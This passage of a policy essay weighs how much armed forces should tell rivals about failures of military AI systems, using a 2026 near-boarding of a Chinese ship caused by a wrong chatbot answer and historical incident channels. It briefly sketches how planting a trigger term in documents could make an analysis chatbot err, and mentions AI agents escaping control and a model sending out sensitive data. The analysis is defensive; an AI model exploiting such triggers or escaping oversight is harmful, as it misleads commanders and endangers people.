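The sender knows too little about the rival's systems to estimate p with confidence. H and V depend on how an accident or a war would unfold. L is slightly easier to estimate, since a force knows what its own system protects, but it doesn't know when the attack would come. The estimates of r come from ordinary software. There seem to be no data on f, because rivals haven't exchanged such reports and then counted their accidents.

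People can also easily get x wrong. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Adam Shostack objected that Swire's model understated how hard it is to know what attackers learn from each attack. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in the comments that it was often hard to estimate. Trials with the force's own testers would give some idea of x, though a foreign team may have different skills and equipment.

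Officials may also have a bias towards secrecy. Swire (2001) argues that government agencies tend to keep more information about computer security secret than is good for society, because they face no market competition. An agency that would be blamed for a leak but get no credit for preventing an accident might exaggerate x and L. It would be sensible to have someone outside the agency review the estimates.

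The rule still shows which conclusions depend on a precise estimate. Releasing the cause before the repair is better than releasing a notice only if x is below 2.5%. The example assumes 2%, and no trial could reliably distinguish the two. The case against releasing the trigger condition before the repair is much firmer, because breaking even would require x to be below 3.9% instead of the assumed 30%, or p to be 77% instead of the assumed 10%.

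### Three versions of a report on the near-boarding

The near-boarding of the Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows how these levels would look in practice. The drafts below are invented, but the first two use only details that the press has already reported. A notice might read:

> This spring, our forces in the Middle East prepared to board one of your ships because of an intelligence error. We discovered the error and called off the operation. It was not part of a wider action against your shipping.

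This notice tells Beijing that American forces were watching the ship and were ready to board it. It doesn't mention AI, so it wouldn't help the Chinese military avoid a similar error. If Beijing didn't already know about the operation, the notice might start a dispute instead of calming one, but Beijing would then have heard about it from Washington and not from CNN.

A report that gave the cause might add:

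> An analyst asked an AI chatbot about the ship's cargo and got a wrong answer. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and commanders did not realise its central claim came from a chatbot. We advise any force that uses chatbots in this way to mark AI-written passages and check them against the original sources before acting.

The advice would help a Chinese commander whatever chatbot his analysts use. An attacker would learn that American analysts ask chatbots about cargo, and that a false answer in the right format can reach a boarding party, but not what to write in a document meant to produce a false answer. The draft leaves out that the chatbot also had intercepted communications to work from, because the advice is just as useful without that detail.

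Nobody has published the trigger condition, so the last draft uses letters for the missing facts:

> The analyst served in Special Operations Command Pacific and used version A of chatbot B. When the chatbot had both the ship's manifest and an intercepted message that mentioned port C, it mistook the ordinary commercial term D for a component of a nuclear weapon.

Anyone who could get term D into a manifest and mention port C in a message might now be able to cause the same error. China would also learn from the report that the United States had read a particular message, and could change how it communicates. The resulting loss of intelligence might do more harm than any attack on the chatbot, and repairing the chatbot wouldn't reduce that harm.

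Naming the analyst's unit adds nothing to safety, but the press has already named it. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), summarising CNN, the analyst belonged to Special Operations Command Pacific. That might interest a foreign intelligence service, since the ship was in the Middle East.

CNN's story also reduced both the risk and the safety benefit of releasing the cause. China can already read most of what the second draft contains, so r for that information is now close to 1, and sending the draft would add little risk. It would mainly confirm that CNN's anonymous sources were right. It would also do less for safety, because Chinese analysts have already drawn lessons from the story. The best time to send the second draft was probably before the leak, once American commands had started checking chatbot answers against their sources.

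### How harmless reports add up

Even notices at the lowest detail level can reveal a pattern when combined. Suppose a force reports the date of each malfunction in its coastal radar but not the cause. The recipient compares six notices with weather records and finds that all six malfunctions happened on days of heavy rain. If heavy rain falls there on one day in ten, the odds of this happening by chance are one in a million. The recipient now knows an important part of the trigger condition.

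Public data can be just as revealing. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident database, describes how private Chinese companies used AI to analyse satellite images and open sources, then published details of American troop and equipment movements. The United States asked for the distribution of satellite imagery to stop. A rival could use similar methods to combine failure reports with weather data, ship tracks and procurement notices.

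A sender therefore has to estimate x for each new report combined with everything already available, including what it has told other countries. It also has to keep a list of what it has released, because an office that sees only the latest report will approve it too easily.

Batching helps because it removes the dates. If the force sends one letter in January saying that its coastal radars malfunctioned six times last year, the recipient can't match the malfunctions to the weather. Delaying each report has a similar effect if the length of the delay varies. If the delay were always 90 days, the recipient could count back to the date of the malfunction.

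Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) suggested that organisations that disclose attacks on their computers keep a random share of the attacks secret, perhaps 20% to 50%, and delay the other disclosures by random periods, until some time after they have cleaned up. Random withholding makes silence harder to interpret. Suppose a rival has tried a decoy that it thinks had an even chance of working. If the force reports every failure, silence means that the decoy didn't work. If the force withholds 30% of failures at random, silence still leaves a 23% chance that the decoy worked. But a report that clearly describes the decoy would confirm its success, so withholding works best together with vague descriptions and random delays.

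Pooled statistics hide individual cases. For example, a force might report 11 misidentifications across all its coastal, naval and air-defence sensors. Totals of that size typically vary by about three from year to year, so a rival that provoked one extra error couldn't detect it in the figures. The same error would stand out in the record of a single radar that normally has none.

All these methods make reports less useful. With batching, a rival's engineers may wait a year to hear of a fault, and they can't learn what to fix from pooled statistics. None of the methods suits a notice meant to calm a crisis, because the notice has to arrive within hours and refer to a particular event. It is usually safe to include the date in such a notice, however, because the rival already knows when the incident happened.

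### Schemes that sort AI safety information

The table compares four ways researchers have proposed to decide who should receive sensitive information about AI. None of them deals with military failure reports, so the last column is an inference.

| Scheme | Intended recipients | How it sorts information | Where a report with a trigger condition would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurnherr | National AI safety institutes | By whether it is proprietary and how much harm a leak could do | Withheld by default |
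| *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* | Researchers who check safety studies | By how widely the evidence can circulate | Vetted experts, or withheld until the risk falls |
| *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* | The public and trusted technical bodies | By level of detail | Trusted bodies only |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Geopolitical rivals | By the risks of cooperating on each area of research | Probably too sensitive to share |

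*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts in other countries. Under its proposal, an institute would ask whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If neither is true, the institute should share the information by default. If either is true, it should withhold the information from the network of institutes, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It should decide anything else case by case.

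Thurnherr would share definitions of an AI incident by default and withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies. She said less detailed incident reports might be shareable. Test results for a new model would stay restricted until the company released it, and sharing them would then be a matter of judgement.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes levels of disclosure for research evidence, from full publication, to publication with attack details removed, to sharing with vetted experts. At the most restrictive level, researchers record that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or protections exist. A sender could similarly tell a rival that a fuller report will follow a repair. This would explain the gaps in the first report, but it would also reveal that the repair isn't finished, so the sender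 should not give a date for the fuller report.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants preferred to share general insights about risks widely and keep detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact parameters, which may be more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere. The same probably holds for failure reports. Many radars may have been trained on too few examples of small vessels in bad weather, but the exact vessel length and speed at which one radar fails may not apply to any other.

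Most of these schemes keep the most sensitive material for recipients the sender trusts. Gekker and colleagues similarly propose using anonymisation, aggregation and access controls to share incident details with trusted peers. A rival armed force isn't a trusted peer, and the sender can't vet its staff or punish them for a leak. The sender would do better to assume that any detailed report it gives a rival will reach every potential attacker.

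Bucknall and colleagues compared areas of AI safety research by whether cooperation between rivals would advance AI capabilities in general, help the other side catch up, expose sensitive information or give the other side a chance to cause harm. They judged shared protocols to be less risky than joint work on testing AI models, because protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. Their examples include standards for reporting AI incidents, which would specify what information to share, with whom, and how serious an incident has to be. Two rivals could therefore agree on a form for failure reports, including which fields to leave empty until the fault is repaired, without revealing any failures.

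## Reporting channels between rivals, false reports and reciprocity

An agreed form for failure reports would show a recipient which fields the sender had left empty, but not whether the completed fields were true. Rivals have told each other about military accidents since the Cold War, and some of those reports were false or incomplete. The channels that lasted mostly carried information that the recipient could check for itself or that revealed little about how a weapon worked.

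### Why a recipient may doubt a report

A force can mislead a rival even if every report it sends is true. If it has ten serious failures in a year and reports only the two mildest, the rival will think the force's systems are safer than they are and will learn nothing from the other eight.

The Soviet account of the Chernobyl disaster was selective. In August 1986, four months after the reactor exploded, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long, detailed explanation. The experts praised its frankness, and their first report blamed mainly the plant's operators. In 1992, they revised the report to put much more weight on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the reaction when operators inserted them to stop it. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983.

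A sender could report only on retired systems, either because raw records are safest to release after a system retires or because it doesn't want to help. The recipient would have trouble telling which. It could ask whether the newer system has the same fault, but even an honest sender would have good reason not to answer.

Inventing a fault is riskier for the sender but could do the recipient more harm. An enemy who wrongly believes that a coastal radar can't identify small boats in heavy rain may send his boats in the rain and lose them. Britain used a false report of this kind in 1944, when Germany was firing V-1 flying bombs at London and many were falling short. German spies whom Britain secretly controlled reported the locations of bombs that had flown too far, but paired them with the times of bombs that had fallen short. The Germans concluded that they were overshooting. According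 to R. V. Jones, the British intelligence scientist who suggested the trick, some of the bombs carried radio transmitters that showed where they were landing, but the Germans trusted their spies instead.

A state that attacked on purpose also has reason to claim a malfunction. Suppose the recipient first puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. If the sender would claim a malfunction after every accident and half its deliberate attacks, the claim should lower the recipient's estimate to 11%. If the sender would claim one after every deliberate attack as well, the estimate should stay at 20%.

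### What an outsider can check

A recipient can most easily check a report of an event that its own sensors recorded. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in August 2000, Russian officials suggested that it had collided with a foreign submarine. Seismic stations in Norway and elsewhere had recorded two shocks about two minutes apart, the second far larger. The signals looked like those of explosions, and Russia's investigation later blamed a torpedo.

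Other checks take much longer. In 1979, more than 60 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and when Soviet doctors presented that explanation in the United States in 1988, some American scientists found it plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped where the victims had been. In 1994, 15 years after the deaths, they reported that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on the same day. The researchers didn't need to enter the laboratory, but they needed Russian permission to work in the city.

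Neither method would explain why software failed. The table shows what a recipient could do with the main claims in a report on a military AI system.

| Claim | How the recipient could check it |
|---|---|
| When and where the system acted | Compare it with radar records, satellite images and ship tracks |
| What the system did | Compare it with observed movements, damage or wreckage |
| Why it failed | Test a similar system, or the same base model if it is open |
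| How often it fails | Almost impossible without the sender's records |
| That the sender has repaired it | Watch later encounters, which can reveal another failure but not prove a repair |

Testing the cause can mislead too. If the rival's radar also mislabels small vessels in bad weather, the explanation becomes more plausible, but many radars might have that weakness whether or not it caused this incident.

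A sender could make a later report more credible by including a digital fingerprint of the full file with its first notice. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. When the sender released the file years later, the recipient could recalculate the code and confirm that the file hadn't changed since the first notice. A match wouldn't show that the account was true.

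### Why a sender stops when nothing comes back

In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In March, the United States said it would stop giving Russia its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces because Russia was no longer providing its own. In June, the United States also withheld most of the treaty's notifications about individual missiles and launchers. Both countries still announced ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

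A state that benefits when its rival's military AI is safer has some reason to keep sending failure reports even if the rival doesn't reply. But its officials have to justify this to critics at home, who can point to the risk of helping an enemy and the lack of any reply.

Silence is also hard to interpret, because the rival may have had nothing to report. If the rival's systems should produce about four reportable failures a year, the chance of a year without any is only 2%. If they should produce one a year, the chance is 37%, and the sender would need about three years of silence, longer than most governments would wait, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

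If the two sides traded reports one for one, a state that owed five reports could send five trivial ones. The United States would also have less to trade than China, because it already publishes many accident investigations and audits. It might be better to match the level of detail in the reports instead of their number. Each side could start by sharing the categories of its failures, and share the causes only after receiving something it could check from the other.

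### The yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to keep well clear of each other and banned simulated attacks. Under the agreement, the two navies exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow, and their delegations met every year to review how the agreement was working.

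At the reviews, officers compared accounts of particular encounters, often with photographs. They exchanged some raw records of what each ship had done, but they didn't have to explain what had happened on board. A captain could admit that his ship had turned the wrong way without saying whether the rudder had jammed. There seems to be no public evidence that the reviews exposed a weakness, and the other side had usually watched the event anyway. The agreement also didn't regulate submerged submarines, whose movements both navies most wanted to hide.

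The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. Published figures suggest that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The agreement can't account for the whole decline, because relations had also improved during the 1970s.

The two navies had similar ships and similar complaints, so both could gain from every meeting. They also kept the discussions professional and largely private. An equivalent for AI would lose one of these advantages. Two crews can agree on how close a drone came, but neither can tell from watching it whether a commander ordered the approach or the software initiated it.

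### American and Chinese military channels

The United States and China signed their own maritime safety agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in January 1998. It set up regular meetings but no rules of behaviour, which the two militaries added only in 2014. The meetings have often turned into arguments about whether American forces may carry out surveillance near China's coast. Public information suggests that the two sides discuss types of unsafe encounter and particular cases both observed, not equipment faults. The meetings are not known to have revealed any weakness on either side.

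The United States gave China its most detailed explanation of a military failure through diplomats. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Jiang Zemin at first wouldn't take a call from President Bill Clinton. In June, the diplomat Thomas Pickering travelled to Beijing to explain the error. Intelligence officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. They had estimated its position from its street number by a method unsuited to targeting, and the databases that should have shown the embassy at that location still listed its old address.

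This explanation reached the cause level and included part of the trigger condition, because it described how a building could be misidentified. It also revealed that American lists of protected sites could miss a building whose occupants had moved. That weakness was probably of little use to an attacker once the United States had changed its checks. China said the explanation was not convincing. Beijing could not inspect the databases, and several simple errors in a row seemed unlikely to people who thought American intelligence was very good.

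In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island. American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in China. The two countries discussed the collision at the maritime talks that September. China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

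The telephone lines have a similar record. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. However, General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021. American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack, and Milley told his counterpart that none was coming, without revealing anything about any weapon.

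Chinese officials may leave the telephone unanswered to show anger, or because the officer needs political approval before speaking. Some also compare safety arrangements to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, because they think American forces would operate even closer to China if collisions seemed less dangerous.

The US and Chinese defence ministries may not agree on who should talk to whom. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that defence chiefs Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun apparently had no separate meeting during the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and suggests that Washington has long avoided treating the Chinese minister as an appropriate counterpart. A hotline may also fail for technical reasons, or the recipient may suspect that a message is fake. Murphy's *Lost Signals* (2026) examines whether leaders can still trust nuclear hotlines as new technologies develop.

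### The 1986 nuclear accident convention

The Soviet Union didn't announce the Chernobyl accident until 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and hours after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By the end of that October, an international convention on early notification was in force. It requires a state to notify others at once of an accident whose radioactive release could cross a border and affect their safety. The state can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

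The convention then lists what the state has to provide, as far as it is available:

- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the known or assumed cause and the likely development, where relevant to the release crossing a border
- the general characteristics of the release
- the weather and water conditions needed to forecast its spread
- the results of environmental monitoring
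- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- the predicted behaviour of the release over time

The list covers the cause, but only the parts that affect the neighbours. Most of its items are facts they need to protect themselves, which a state can supply without explaining a reactor's design. An equivalent list for an AI agent that had escaped control might include whether it was still running, which networks it had reached and how to block it. The recipient would need to know these things before the cause.

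The convention also sets the threshold for a notice in advance, although the state that had the accident first judges whether the accident meets it. Each state must name a contact point, and the IAEA must keep its own available around the clock.

Accidents with nuclear weapons fall under a separate article, under which states "may" report them. All five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. After an explosion during a Russian weapons test near Nyonoksa killed at least five people in August 2019, Russian officials gave changing accounts of what happened. Several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity for the nuclear test ban organisation also stopped sending data, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said sending it was voluntary.

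Washington and Moscow had accepted a stricter duty in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Even that agreement required only notice, so neither side had to reveal why its weapon had failed.

### Two proposals for AI incidents

In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 naval incidents agreement. States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, to make accidental escalation less likely and reduce uncertainty about whether a person had intended a machine's actions. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

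Outsiders could check compliance by watching the drones, so neither side would have to open its software to inspection. But a programmer can't code "keep well clear" without choosing a distance. If every drone turned away at 500 metres, an opponent could use that rule to herd them. The agreement could therefore expose a weakness even if nobody sent a failure report. At a yearly review of encounters, like the navies', the two sides would mostly exchange notices and categories. No rival states seem to have adopted the proposal.

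A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California proposed incident sharing. The proceedings, published by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, also list crisis hotlines, joint testing and other measures, and draw on sectors such as aviation and cybersecurity.

The workshop focused mainly on large general-purpose models and the companies that build them. A company can describe how its chatbot misled a user without revealing military information such as the location of a missile battery. The proposal could still help armed forces that use the same base models, but it doesn't settle how much a military should tell a rival about a weapon.

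### How the United States and China agreed to an incident channel

In mid-September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Either government could then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes the proposals, which include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

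On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke in New York after talks with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. China's state news agency said only that they had discussed AI-related issues, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, which left out chip export controls. CNN had revealed the near-boarding of the Chinese ship two days before Bessent spoke, but there seems to be no public evidence that the story prompted the proposal.

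China's first account of the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, dated 25 September, said that the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that AI must stay under human control. The agreement on a channel appeared later, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late that night in Washington, and in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which followed on 26 September. The American wording in the table is as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

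| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference could matter if somebody later argued that "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced models, because an ordinary radar classifier would then fall outside the channel.

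The channel's status remained unclear for weeks. On 3 October, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Bessent may have given the interview before the summit statements, or he may have meant that only the details were still to be proposed. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

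Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described warm gestures and continuing disputes over AI chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called on the two countries to address AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. By early December, there seemed to be no public announcement that the promised November exchange had taken place as a separate meeting, or that either government had used the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

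### What the channel covers

Neither government has said publicly whether the channel covers military systems. The original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, which could easily include them. But according to Brown, the examples Bessent gave in his interview with the news site Axios were uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also mentioned a Chinese model, Kimi, that had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), in his November speech he described alerts about serious incidents involving a nation's own models.

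China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put military matters in a separate paragraph, which said the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. A report of a malfunctioning drone might therefore belong in the military channel, the AI channel, both or neither. The false report about the Chinese ship would be even harder to assign, because it came from a chatbot but the near-clash was military, and the public doesn't know whose model was involved.

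There is no public threshold for reporting either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify what counted as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Unless the governments agree on a threshold, each will presumably apply its own. These might differ greatly because, as Lonergan points out, China also treats AI as a risk to the Communist Party's hold on power. Beijing might report, or expect reports about, political content that Washington wouldn't consider an incident.

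The United States is still working out its own approach to AI incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines incidents to include attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That definition could include the ship case, but it comes from domestic work and doesn't bind the reporting channel. NIST also lists sharing incident information and deciding who is responsible for what as future work.

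Bessent and He lead the economic talks between the two countries, so the people answering the AI line may not have access to military information. A Pentagon report might have to pass through another department first, which would delay a notice needed within hours.

As publicly described, the channel would carry alerts, with no commitment from either side to explain their cause. Bessent expects the wider dialogue to include sharing good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command. That could help both sides prevent accidents, and it resembles Horowitz and Scharre's suggestion that states share how they organise tests, but it doesn't involve describing particular failures. Nobody is known to have used the channel, so it is not known to have exposed any weakness.

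### Supporters and sceptics in both countries

American supporters mostly argue that talking should become routine before there is a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make that case in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Bessent presents the channel as a way to prevent misunderstanding between two competing systems, and in November he told his audience to have no illusions about the systems' differences.

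Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. He said it suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). A Fudan University commentary (2026), written in May before the channel existed, called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising.

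On the American side, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warned that distrust could hinder progress, according to EconoTimes. He thought cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the governments lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical event for an attack. Trump agreed to the alert system but said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

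Public Chinese criticism of the channel is harder to find, perhaps partly because Chinese commentators rarely attack an agreement that Xi has just made. A Chinese officer could still raise the seat-belt objection, arguing that a quick American apology for a malfunctioning drone would make it easier for the United States to keep flying drones near China. He could also point out that Washington wants openness about AI incidents while restricting the chips that China needs to build AI.

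Both sets of doubts are reasonable, but they apply less to notices than to fuller failure reports. An alert about an incident that both sides have seen carries little risk for the sender and gives the recipient something to check. The governments could begin by naming the offices at each end and exchanging regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow have long done on their hotline. The tests would show before a crisis whether anyone is answering.
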